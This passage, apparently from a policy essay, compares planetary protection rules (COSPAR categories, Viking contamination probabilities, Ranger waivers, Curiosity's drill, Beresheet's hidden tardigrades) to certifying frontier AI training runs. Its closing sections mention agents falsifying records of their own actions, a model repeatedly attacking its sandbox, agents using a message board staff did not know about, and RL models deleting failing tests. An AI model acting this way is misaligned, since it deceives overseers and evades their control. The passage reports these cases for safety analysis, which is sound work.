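The European spacecraft JUICE shows how a team can meet that test. It is due to reach Jupiter in July 2031 and to spend its final year orbiting the moon Ganymede (Witasse, Sarri and colleagues, 2026, *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission*). A 2013 analysis found that debris from a crash on Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice above the temperature limit, which supported assigning the mission to Category II. COSPAR expects that it would be very hard to make such a case for missions to Europa or Saturn's moon Enceladus, because both moons may have water near the surface.

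### What a restricted return requires

NASA quarantined samples from the Moon in 1969, but they now count as "unrestricted Earth return" and need no containment. Samples from Mars are "restricted". The returning spacecraft must not crash destructively, and the mission must "break the chain of contact", meaning nothing from Mars may reach the Earth or the Moon unless it is sterile or sealed. Scientists must then test the samples for life and biological hazards, or sterilise them, before distributing any of them.

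The policy also covers failures on the return trip. If the team believe that the container has leaked and they cannot sterilise the sample, the spacecraft should not return to Earth. Apollo's planners could not have adopted this rule because they had to bring three astronauts home.

For small bodies and icy worlds, six questions determine whether a return is restricted. They ask whether most of the scientific evidence indicates that:

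1. the body never had liquid water;
2. it never had a usable source of energy;
3. it never had enough organic matter, or the ingredients for it, to support life;
4. it was heated above 160°C after its water disappeared;
5. it received enough radiation to sterilise Earth life;
6. equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, for instance in meteorites.

One "yes" releases the mission from containment, and "uncertain" counts as "no". The sixth question resembles the cosmic-ray argument for colliders, because both rely on the same kind of event having already happened naturally. *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had proposed restricting every return from an icy world, but COSPAR kept the questions.

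The mission bears the burden of proof on these questions, but the standard of proof is low. COSPAR asks for "the preponderance of scientific evidence", and in law a preponderance means only more likely than not. A team that is 60% sure of a single answer could bring its samples home without containment.

COSPAR's current policy sets no maximum probability that a restricted sample will escape. According to *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (2019), written for a Japanese mission to the moons of Mars, an earlier COSPAR policy required the chance that a returned sample contained even one unsterilised particle 10 nanometres or more across to be below 10<sup>−6</sup>. The current policy sets explicit probabilities for protecting Mars and the icy worlds, but none for protecting the Earth, where it relies on absolute rules about crashing and containment.

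The 10<sup>−4</sup> limit is therefore unsuitable for an activity that might kill people. By Kent's measure, a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

### Where the 10<sup>−4</sup> limit came from

Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman devised the probability method in the 1960s. They wanted a 99.9% chance that scientists could complete about 1,200 experiments on Mars before a spacecraft contaminated it, and they worked backwards from this goal to the risk each lander could be allowed to pose.

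A COSPAR study group that included Sagan met in Florence in May 1964 to set a standard. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, recalled that each member present gave a best estimate for every quantity in the equation. The group used these estimates to set a limit of 10<sup>−4</sup> on the chance that a lander would carry a single living organism. The National Research Council (2012), in *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions*, found no recorded rationale for the figure and could not construct one. The 1967 paper describes how the group reached the limit but not why its members believed their estimates.

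*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, written after a NASA meeting in December 1965, found that Sagan and Coleman's original calculation used logarithms to the wrong base, which made their limit more than twice as high as it should have been. The number of missions was a bigger problem. The critic worked backward from COSPAR's limit and found that it made sense only if about 555 landers went to Mars, apparently within a decade. With a more realistic 30 landers, the same goal would have allowed a limit of about 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, roughly twenty times looser.

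COSPAR added a second limit in 1969, a 10<sup>−3</sup> chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period of exploration, and gave each spacefaring nation a share of it. NASA then needed a way to calculate the chance that one mission would contaminate a planet.

### A worked case

The usual formula multiplies the number of organisms on the spacecraft by the fraction that passes each barrier between the launch pad and a growing colony:

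*P*<sub>c</sub> = *N* × *R* × *P*<sub>S</sub> × *P*<sub>I</sub> × *P*<sub>R</sub> × *P*<sub>g</sub>

Here *N* is the number of organisms before sterilisation and *R* is the fraction left afterwards. *P*<sub>S</sub> is the chance that an organism survives the flight, *P*<sub>I</sub> the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, *P*<sub>R</sub> the chance that the organism gets out of the spacecraft, and *P*<sub>g</sub> the chance that it grows.

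Suppose a lander that nobody has sterilised is certain to reach Mars, so *R* and *P*<sub>I</sub> are both 1. It carries 3 × 10<sup>5</sup> spores. One in 10,000 survives the flight, one in 1,000 of the survivors gets out, and one in 1,000 of those can grow:

3 × 10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>

This is the expected number of spores that grow, but at such a small value it is also a good estimate of the chance that any grow. The lander meets a 10<sup>−4</sup> limit by a factor of about three. If one released spore in 100 can grow instead of one in 1,000, the estimate rises to 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and the lander fails.

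Nobody can measure the growth figure. Laboratories can test microbes in simulated Martian conditions, but the danger is that microbes will reach a warm, wet spot that no one has found. The only direct test would be to release Earth microbes all over Mars, which the rule exists to prevent.

The chance of release can also be misjudged. The original calculation assumed an intact landing, for which one in 1,000 is plausible because most spores are sealed inside the lander. Sagan and colleagues thought the chance of a crash was probably at least one in ten, and expected a spacecraft that hit Mars at 6 kilometres per second to be pulverised. If a crash released every spore, the average chance of release would be about 0.1 and the result would rise to 3 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, thirty times the limit.

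### How the growth figure kept changing

Estimates of *P*<sub>g</sub> for Mars varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). Putting some of these estimates into the worked case shows how much the result depends on *P*<sub>g</sub>.

| Estimate | Chance of growth | Result in the worked case |
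|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Coleman, 1960s (also covers survival and spread on Mars) | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, fails |
| Expert review, 1970 | 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, passes |
| NASA's choice for Viking | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, passes |
| 1978 committee, top 6 centimetres of soil away from the poles | Below 10<sup>−10</sup> | Below 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, passes |
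| 1978 committee, polar ice caps | Below 10<sup>−7</sup> | Below 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, passes |

NASA's choice for Viking was sensibly cautious. The 1970 reviewers put the chance that the true figure was above 10<sup>−4</sup> at less than one in a thousand, and NASA picked a value between 10<sup>−4</sup> and their best estimate. The agency then heated each Viking lander to more than 111°C for 35 hours.

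Viking's instruments found strong oxidants in the soil, which destroy organic matter, and detected no organic compounds. The committee behind the National Research Council's *Recommendations on Quarantine Policy for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, and Titan* (1978) considered growth extremely unlikely but knew of "no quantitative basis" for putting a number on it. NASA needed a number for its formula, so the committee "reluctantly" supplied one by multiplying six guesses:

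- 10<sup>−2</sup> for suitable liquid water
- 10<sup>−1</sup> for surviving repeated freezing and thawing
- 10<sup>−1</sup> for avoiding lethal ultraviolet light
- 10<sup>−2</sup> for the right organic compounds
- 10<sup>−3</sup> for the absence of strong oxidants
- 10<sup>−1</sup> for being a microbe that can live without oxygen

The product is 10<sup>−10</sup>, but the guesses are not independent. The committee took the missing organic compounds as a sign of how powerful the oxidants were, so a spot without oxidants might have plenty of organic matter. The chance of a spot meeting both conditions would then be nearer 10<sup>−3</sup> than 10<sup>−5</sup>. That correction alone would make growth 100 times more likely.

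Based on the new figures, the committee concluded that an ordinary soft lander away from the poles would no longer need heat sterilisation. *Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission* reports that a 1991 NASA workshop agreed almost unanimously that the figures were either appropriate or should be lower still.

A year later, in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, another expert group combined the 10<sup>−10</sup> growth figure with its own estimates for survival and release. It found that a lander could carry about 10<sup>11</sup> organisms and still meet the 10<sup>−3</sup> limit. That is 100,000 per square centimetre on a spacecraft with a surface of 100 square metres. The group presented this as a reason to abandon the calculation. It agreed that Earth microbes were very unlikely to grow on Mars, but a lander that dirty would ruin any later search for life nearby,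 and the formula did not account for that.

COSPAR had already switched to categories in 1984, at NASA's suggestion. The paperwork no longer included the growth figure, but as the National Academies pointed out, anyone who accepts a limit on spores as safe is still assuming something about how likely they are to grow. In the worked case, 300,000 spores are acceptable only if fewer than about one in 300 released spores can grow.

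### Seven questions instead of one product

The probability method remained in use for icy moons. In 2000, a National Research Council report used it to calculate a 3.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> chance of contaminating Europa. In 2012 the council advised against the method. Its committee thought that only one factor in the calculation, the chance of landing at a geologically active site, could be estimated with any confidence, and that estimates of the others might be wrong by orders of magnitude.

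Even the starting count of microbes on a spacecraft was doubtful. Fewer than 1% of the kinds of microbe found in nature grow readily in a laboratory, so a test that counts colonies in a dish misses most of the microbes on board. Many of these would die on the way, but some that cannot survive heat can survive radiation and vacuum, and the spore test does not detect those either.

The committee's other objection was that the factors are not independent. Suppose one microbe in 1,000 survives the radiation on the way to Jupiter and one in 1,000 survives the radiation around Europa. Multiplying gives one in a million. But the microbes that survive the journey are the radiation-resistant ones, and most of them may survive the radiation around Europa too, so the true figure could be close to one in 1,000.

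Ignoring dependence can also make a mission look more dangerous than it is. If 1,000 microbes survive and the spacecraft has a 10<sup>−5</sup> chance of hitting an active area, multiplying the two gives 10<sup>−2</sup>. But all 1,000 land in the same place, so the chance of contaminating the ocean is at most 10<sup>−5</sup>.

Mission teams could also add factors until their estimate met the limit. NASA's Juno mission to Jupiter met the 10<sup>−4</sup> limit only after its analysis included the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa. This factor was legitimate, since engineers had modelled such impacts. But every added factor below one makes the product smaller, and the method has no rule for when to stop adding them.

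The National Research Council proposed seven yes-or-no questions for icy bodies, each answered from current data:

1. Does the destination lack liquid water?
2. Does it lack any chemical element that Earth life needs?
3. Are its physical conditions beyond the known limits of Earth life?
4. Does it lack an accessible source of chemical energy?
5. Is the chance that the spacecraft touches a habitable environment within 1,000 years below 10<sup>−4</sup>?
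6. Would a lack of complex nutrients stop microbes from recovering after radiation and drying?
7. Would five hours at 60°C kill everything aboard that could multiply there?

If the answer to any of the first six questions is "yes", the mission needs only routine cleaning and monitoring. If only the seventh answer is "yes", it also needs the mild heating. If every answer is "no", the team must heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours or cancel the mission.

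This method avoids compounding six or seven guesses, but one wrong "yes" releases the spacecraft, however worrying the other answers are. It works best if people say "yes" only when the evidence is overwhelming.

### The case for keeping numbers

COSPAR did not follow the 2012 advice for icy worlds, and there are respectable reasons for that. Its current policy still requires a probability below 10<sup>−4</sup> and lists survival, impact and growth among the factors to consider.

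The yes-or-no questions still involve probabilities. The fifth contains the same 10<sup>−4</sup> limit, and whoever answers the others must decide how much doubt is compatible with a "yes". A published calculation lets critics see such decisions. The error in Sagan and Coleman's logarithms was found because they had written down their equation and its inputs.

Numerical risk estimates can also be added up across missions. The 2012 committee assumed at most one mission per decade to each icy body for 1,000 years. A hundred missions with a risk of 10<sup>−4</sup> each carry a total risk of about 1%. Yes-or-no results can't be added this way, and a body that many missions visit could be at considerable risk even if every mission passed.

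Planners can use a formula to compare precautions too. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* extended NASA's method to treat separately each way that microbes might escape, and put the risk from each Viking lander at 6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. With such a breakdown, a team can see whether extra cleaning or a safer landing would reduce the risk more. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, weighed the losses from contamination against those from failing to collect data, and suggested that the quarantine rules might be too strict. Their conclusion is open to dispute, but they could not have raised the issue using a list of yes-or-no questions.

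The 2012 committee allowed calculation where scientific data "unequivocally define" every factor and show that the factors are independent. That test is demanding, but the Ganymede analysis suggests a workable version. It depends mainly on comparing a transport time of at least 7,000 years with a 1,000-year limit, so an error in the number of spores aboard would hardly matter. The worked case for Mars, by contrast, passes by a factor of three, while its growth figure is uncertain by a factor of millions. Such a calculation can help identify the weakest assumption, but with that much uncertainty it is of little use for deciding whether to launch.

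### Sorting a model before it exists

COSPAR can assign a mission's category years before launch because scientists have already studied the target through telescopes and with earlier probes, and the target will change little before the spacecraft arrives.

Developers know only part of what they would need to sort a planned AI model in this way. The type of mission corresponds well to the conditions of the run: whether it includes RL, which tools the model can use, whether the machines have a network connection, and how well the developer protects the weights. Developers choose all of these and can state them in advance. Pretraining on isolated machines differs from an RL run with command-line access much as an orbiter differs from a lander.

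The counterpart of the target body is the model, with its abilities and dispositions, which doesn't exist until the run creates it. Earlier models provide evidence about a new one, but the new one may still need different precautions, as neighbouring moons can. Io and Europa both orbit Jupiter, yet Io is in Category I and Europa needs the strictest precautions. A formula would not solve this problem, because its answer would depend largely on the chance that the future model will try to escape, which, like the growth figure, nobody can measure beforehand.

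COSPAR's default for icy worlds is more useful here. Under a similar rule, every frontier training run would start in the strictest category, and a developer who wanted lighter precautions would have to show why they were enough. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards* proposed a similar approach for landers, in which NASA would stop counting spores, assume that the entire spacecraft was made of garden soil, and heat it long enough to sterilise even that. For a 2,000-pound lander, this meant killing all but one spore in 10<sup>15</sup>.

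That proposal works only because heat kills microbes at a rate that engineers can measure in advance. AI developers have no treatment that removes dangerous dispositions as reliably. The strictest category for a training run would therefore have to rely on containment, security and frequent testing, and a run that could not meet those requirements would have to wait.

The category would also have to change as the model did. For sample returns, COSPAR says a team should abandon the sample if new evidence changes the return from unrestricted to restricted and the team cannot assure a safe return. An AI developer could similarly assign a provisional category before pretraining, review it at every checkpoint, and agree beforehand to stop if a new category required safeguards the developer did not have. Unlike a sample, which can be left in space indefinitely, an abandoned model would need guarding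 against theft until the developer deleted every copy.

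## How planetary protection rules have been breached

COSPAR can publish a limit on the number of spores a Mars lander may carry, but only governments can stop a lander that exceeds it from launching. Governments depend on space agencies, launch regulators and private companies to tell them what is on board.

### From the treaty to the launch pad

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency, a company or a charity carries them out, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private missions. Article IX requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. Under the same article, a state with reason to believe that a planned mission could harmfully interfere with other countries' peaceful activities in space must consult them first.

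The treaty does not define harmful contamination or appropriate measures. *Planetary Protection Obligations in Space Exploration Law and Ethics* (Singam, 2022) explains that it also gives injured parties little basis for a claim. The duty to consult protects other countries' activities but may not protect the planet itself. Liability rules cover damage to states, people and their property, but no state can own Mars, so a company that contaminated it might not be liable to anyone.

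States have also had trouble checking on one another. In the 1960s the United States shared details of how it built its spacecraft, while the Soviet Union said little more than that it would decontaminate its own, according to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015). This worried scientists elsewhere, because one country's contaminated lander could spoil every country's search for life.

COSPAR's voluntary policy supplies the detail that the treaty lacks. Space agencies and national regulators decide how to apply it (Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues, *Planetary protection*, 2023). NASA makes its own version binding on its own missions. A study for the White House, *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019), found that NASA has no legal mandate to make private companies follow it.

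Private launches from the United States need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews the payload first. Accounts differ on how far this review goes. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)* reports that it incorporates COSPAR's rules by reference. But Moro-Aguilar and Tennen, in *Planetary Protection*, write that countries have not applied COSPAR's policy to private missions in their regulations. Locke and colleagues could not establish whether the FAA's parent department could make a company keep following NASA's rules after launch. Most likely, the FAA can ask about contamination when deciding whether to license a launch, but no regulation sets the standard a company must meet or names anyone to supervise the mission on its way to Mars.

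### Ranger: waivers under schedule pressure

Ranger was a series of robotic Moon probes run by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. In December 1960 NASA's leaders ordered that no mission should fly without an adequate sterilisation plan. The order came too late for the engineers to design the spacecraft around it. They settled on baking the parts at 125°C for 24 hours, cleaning the assembled probe with alcohol and filling the rocket's nose cone with a toxic gas for 11 hours. A JPL biologist estimated that about 85% of the electronic components would survive the baking. James Burke, who managed the project, ranked reliability first and sterilisation fourteenth among 16 competing requirements.

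Baking made cables brittle, weakened soldered joints and caused capacitors to leak (Hall, 1977, *Lunar Impact*). In tests, parts of Ranger 3 failed far more often than parts of an otherwise identical model that had not been heated. JPL could not trace any single failure to heat, but it asked NASA headquarters for waivers and got them. The first, in late 1961, covered sensitive parts of a capsule that was to land a seismometer on the Moon. Others followed for batteries, transistors, switches and rocket propellant. The launch was due in January 1962, and JPL's managers were anxious to catch up with the Soviet Union.

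JPL told NASA which parts of Ranger 3 it had left unheated, and warned that the heating had probably made the other parts less reliable.

By July 1962 Rolph Hastrup, who ran the sterilisation programme, believed it was a serious risk to the missions. He wanted NASA to relax the requirements and to tell the public beforehand so that people would not be "shocked". In August he asked for a complete reappraisal of the policy. His superior preferred to wait for evidence from one more flight. Ranger 5 lost its solar power soon after launch that October and drifted past the Moon.

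A NASA board of inquiry concluded that heat sterilisation had contributed to the probes' poor performance and should stop at once. In December NASA and JPL agreed to stop using both heat and gas sterilisation, though NASA's later history dates the order to stop the heating to November. The change became official policy in September 1963, nearly two years after the first waivers. NASA announced it in a news release (1963) that also set out sterilisation procedures for missions to the planets.

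The flight record doesn't settle whether the heat was to blame.

| Probe | Launch | Baked parts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger 1 | August 1961 | No | Stuck in a low Earth orbit |
| Ranger 2 | November 1961 | No | Burned up in the atmosphere |
| Ranger 3 | January 1962 | Yes, with waivers | Missed the Moon by 23,000 miles |
| Ranger 4 | April 1962 | Yes, with waivers | Went out of control and hit the far side |
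| Ranger 5 | October 1962 | Yes, with waivers | Lost power and missed by 450 miles |
| Ranger 6 | January 1964 | No | Hit the Moon but sent no pictures |
| Ranger 7 | July 1964 | No | Sent back close-up pictures |

Heat was probably not the main cause of the Ranger failures, though it may well have weakened a probe that was already fragile. Unheated probes failed before and after the heated ones, and engineers suspected that a loose flake of metal had short-circuited Ranger 4. However, Mariner 2, a related spacecraft that JPL had not sterilised, flew successfully past Venus in December 1962. *Planetary Protection, Parts, and Perception* (Pugel, 2022) also attributes most of the failures to other causes. Pugel interviewed long-serving NASA engineers and found that the story of Ranger, passed down through generations, had left engineers reluctant to sterilise anything larger than a component.

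There was still a good scientific argument for relaxing the rule. *Comments and Recommendations Concerning an Operational Policy*, an undated paper from the period, argued that Earth microbes could not be expected to multiply on the Moon's surface and that a Soviet probe had presumably carried some there already. It therefore opposed treatments that made the Rangers less reliable, but insisted on complete sterilisation for Mars.

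NASA granted its first sterilisation waivers months before July 1962, when a group of scientists advised that contaminating the Moon was less serious than contaminating a planet. Only NASA could have refused the waivers, and it wanted the launches to go ahead. Each request covered a few more parts, so nobody had to decide at the outset whether a partly sterilised probe was acceptable.

### Curiosity: late notice to the reviewer

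NASA's Curiosity rover left for Mars in November 2011 with a rock drill. The agreed plan was to keep its three drill bits in a sterile box until after the landing, when the rover's arm would take them out one at a time, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*. Before launch, engineers began to worry that a rough landing might damage the mechanism for loading the bits. They opened the box and fitted one bit to the drill so that the rover would have at least one it could use, the South China Morning Post reported.

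This was a sensible precaution against losing one of the mission's most promising instruments, but the engineers failed to first tell Catharine Conley, NASA's planetary protection officer.

Accounts of the delay differ slightly. Conley told Space.com that the project had asked only "several months ago" for permission to depart from its plan, and she called this very late. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that she learned about the open box shortly before the launch, too late to fix the problem. "It is not responsible for us not to follow our own rules," she told the newspaper.

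The rover flew anyway, and formally it broke no rule. In a radio interview carried by WKNO FM (2012), Conley explained that hardware needed to be sterile only if it might touch ice. Nobody expected ice at Gale Crater, near the Martian equator, so clean hardware was enough. The Los Angeles Times had described a stricter rule, under which every part that touched the surface, including the wheels, had to be sterile. Both accounts could be right if the mission's original plan set a stricter standard than the landing site turned out to require.

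Conley called the choice of site "a sort of saving grace". If the rover had been heading for ice, she would have had to accept a contaminated drill or ask for a delay. The mission had already slipped by two years, and good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months. A reviewer who learns of a problem late can still refuse, but refusing is much more expensive by then.

It was not a one-off either. In a part of the interview posted by WFSU Public Media (2012), Conley was asked whether the team should have consulted her before opening the box. She replied that this was standard practice but "doesn't always happen that way".

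### The Tesla Roadster: a gap in jurisdiction

In February 2018 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, tested its new Falcon Heavy rocket. Test flights usually carry a block of concrete or steel as a dummy payload. SpaceX instead launched Musk's Tesla Roadster, a used sports car that nobody had sterilised, into an orbit around the Sun that crosses the orbit of Mars.

The flight was no secret, because SpaceX had advertised it and broadcast it live. NASA's planetary protection officer would have reviewed a NASA spacecraft bound for Mars, but had no say over SpaceX's. The FAA licensed the launch and was the only American body that could have stopped it on planetary protection grounds. Once the car had left the Earth, no agency had clear authority over it.

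SpaceX probably did not break any rule, and nobody penalised it. COSPAR's policy did not bind the company, and Article IX places its duties on the US government. The practical risk was also small, since SpaceX did not aim the car at Mars and a collision in the next few decades is very unlikely.

The same gap would matter far more for a private lander. Some company representatives told Locke and colleagues that NASA's policy did not and should not apply to them. In the same study, planetary protection experts said that companies that ignored the policy could irrevocably harm future science.

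### Beresheet: concealment by a supplier

Beresheet was an Israeli Moon lander operated by the non-profit SpaceIL. It launched from Florida on a SpaceX rocket on 22 February 2019 and crashed on the Moon on 11 April. It carried a "Lunar Library", an archive about the size of a DVD, supplied by the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that sends copies of human culture into space.

That August the foundation's head, Nova Spivack, revealed that the library had contained tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme cold, radiation and vacuum. He had added them at the last minute, in its epoxy and sealing tape. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," he said of SpaceIL and the spacecraft's builder. He said space agencies disliked last-minute changes, so the foundation "just decided to take the risk".

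SpaceIL had followed the procedure. It applied for a payload review in February 2018, and the FAA gave its decision that July. Both organisations knew about the library, and either could have objected to the tardigrades if it had known about them, but only Spivack's side did.

The regulator might have approved the tardigrades, because Category II missions, such as one-way trips to the Moon, need only documents. The Space Review accepts that the cargo may have complied, but points out that it was the regulator's job to determine this before launch. It cites a space lawyer's point that operators can't license themselves.

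Under Article VI both the United States and Israel were responsible for the mission, but little happened afterwards. Even a fine might not have deterred anyone. In 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after US regulators had refused it a licence. It paid a $900,000 fine and within weeks raised $25 million in a funding round that depended on the satellites being in orbit.

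### Reforms since 2019

NASA set up an independent review board in 2019, led by the planetary scientist Alan Stern. The board found some of the rules out of date and recommended lighter categories for much of the Moon and parts of Mars. It also considered the tardigrades, and advised punishing those responsible for a breach instead of adding checks for everyone. That would spare honest operators some paperwork, but it only works when someone finds out about the breach, and the world learned about the tardigrades because Spivack chose to talk about them.

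In July 2020 NASA moved most of the Moon into Category I, which has the fewest requirements. It kept Category II for historic landing sites and for the permanently shadowed regions near the poles, which may hold ice. COSPAR kept the whole Moon in Category II. Beresheet crashed on an open plain, the Sea of Serenity, so NASA would now require very little of a similar mission.

Private missions have proved harder to regulate. Locke and colleagues set out three choices for the US government: hold companies to NASA's rules, hold them to the same goals but let them choose their methods, or write separate goals based directly on the treaty. The first might make some missions too expensive. The second needs a regulator with enough expertise to judge unfamiliar methods. The third could leave companies with a lower standard than the government sets for itself.

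A White House strategy of December 2020 called for clearer rules on private missions but did not create a regulator. In August 2025 a presidential order gave the Commerce Department 150 days to propose a way of authorising private space activities that fall under Article VI but that existing rules do not clearly cover. The deadline fell in January 2026, so the gap that Locke and colleagues had described was still open at the start of that year. An American company planning its own Mars landing needed a launch licence, but no agency had clear authority over contamination after the launch.

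### Whether the rules were worth their cost

Some people who break or bend these rules think the rules are bad, and they have good reasons. Locke and colleagues interviewed more than 50 people in the field and found estimates that protecting Mars takes 3% to 14% of a mission's budget. On a mission costing $2.5 billion, roughly the price of Curiosity, that is $75 million to $350 million. One private-sector interviewee put the figure as high as 40%. The true cost may be unknowable because the precautions are so hard to separate from the rest of the engineering.

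Critics worry even more that the rules prevent some research from happening. A team may choose a less promising landing site because a better one would require a cleaner spacecraft. If so, rules intended to protect the search for life on Mars are also slowing it. Other interviewees, a minority, thought NASA was already not cautious enough.

Singam defends the rules because a contaminated planet, unlike money, cannot be replaced. Singam also cites mission designers who believe that much of the expense is avoidable because it comes from applying the requirements unsystematically. The argument about permanence is strong for places where Earth life might grow. It is much weaker for the Moon's dry surface, where microbes would stay where they landed and probably never multiply, so relaxing the lunar rules in 1963 and 2020 was sound policy.

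None of this excuses how people departed from the rules. Conley might well have approved the change to Curiosity's drill if the engineers had asked in time, and the FAA might have approved the tardigrades. An operator that makes such decisions alone will sometimes get them right, but nobody else can tell in advance when it will. If a rule is outdated, it should be revised publicly before a particular launch depends on the change.

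### The same failures in a training run

A company that certifies its own training run is most exposed to the failure that occurred on Ranger. It would write the requirements, judge requests for exceptions and profit from going ahead. Exceptions would tend to come one at a time, each with a good engineering reason. The company might excuse one type of task from monitoring, for example, or leave a few network connections open, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

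Late notice is almost as likely, because engineers change a run while it is in progress. The OpenAI staff who dealt with the July outage, for instance, had not heard about the agents' message board. Unlike Conley, who could not recall a rover, the company can pause a run at a checkpoint while reviewers catch up.

Gaps in jurisdiction can exist within a company as well as between governments. For example, a certificate for training might not cover evaluations like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Whether an outside authority could then intervene depends on AI law, which may also have gaps.

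Concealment is the hardest of these failures for an honest company to guard against. Developers can buy training tasks, graders and software from outside suppliers, any of whom might make an undeclared change. The model can also mislead the people certifying it, as the agents did when they falsified some records of their own actions. SpaceIL's paperwork was in order because it described what SpaceIL believed was on board. A developer that relied on suppliers' declarations and the model's own logs could likewise certify a run in good faith and be wrong.

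## What can be predicted about a model before it is trained

A developer planning a frontier training run has no model to inspect, so a pre-run safety case must rely on predictions. Developers can predict a new model's average error on text quite well. They are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do, and worse still at predicting how it will behave.

### How scaling laws predict loss

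During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number.

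A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of earlier runs. A simple version is:

*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constants *a* and *b* describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

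Suppose a company trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and gets losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. The first step cut the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.08, so each gain was 0.8 times the previous one. The next tenfold increase should cut it by another 0.064, to about 0.76. (If the smallest run counts as one unit of compute, *E* and *a* are both 0.5 and *b* is about 0.1.)

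Smaller runs are good evidence about a larger run's loss because the developer measures loss in each. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the forecast assumes that the large run uses the same methods and similar data, and the trend could still change at a scale nobody has tried.

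Trends over time are less dependable than scaling laws. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that these losses fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later models. The trend combines changes in compute, data and methods, so this doesn't refute scaling laws. An engineer with small runs that used the new methods might have predicted the improvement, but outsiders had no such runs.

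### Why abilities are harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, most of it unrelated to any particular danger. A large change in what the model can do can also appear as only a small change in that average. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 8% of the time, and at 98%, 36%. A series of small models would fail almost every attempt, so testing them would give little warning of the rise.

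The scoring method adds further noise. If a model assigns 40% probability to the correct answer on a multiple-choice question, its loss on that answer is the same however the other 60% is divided. But it is marked right if the three wrong answers have 20% each, and wrong if one of them has 45%.

OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to predict a model's capabilities from its log-perplexity. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right next piece of text rose from 37% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted new mathematics from that change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no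 one on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but that forecast is too vague to use in a safety case.

RL then changes the model's abilities without necessarily changing its pretraining loss. Anthropic compares models using an index that, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, combines many benchmarks into a single score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's article:

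| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but their scores are 22 points apart, and that much of the gain came from RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3.

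Small RL runs can help predict the behavior a larger run will produce, mainly when the small runs go wrong. If a small run teaches the model to delete failing tests, a larger run with the same graders will probably do so too. A small run that shows no such problem is weaker evidence, because the model may not have been capable enough to find the loophole. OpenAI's evidence from smaller runs during its August pause would have had this limitation.

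### Dispositions, and models that recognise tests

Nobody has found a scaling law for a model's dispositions, and OpenAI's recent models suggest that a simple extrapolation could be badly wrong. The long-running model kept attacking its sandbox where older models had given up, but Astra later left alone the tempting targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had often gone after. A forecast that behavior would steadily improve, or steadily worsen, would have missed one of these changes.

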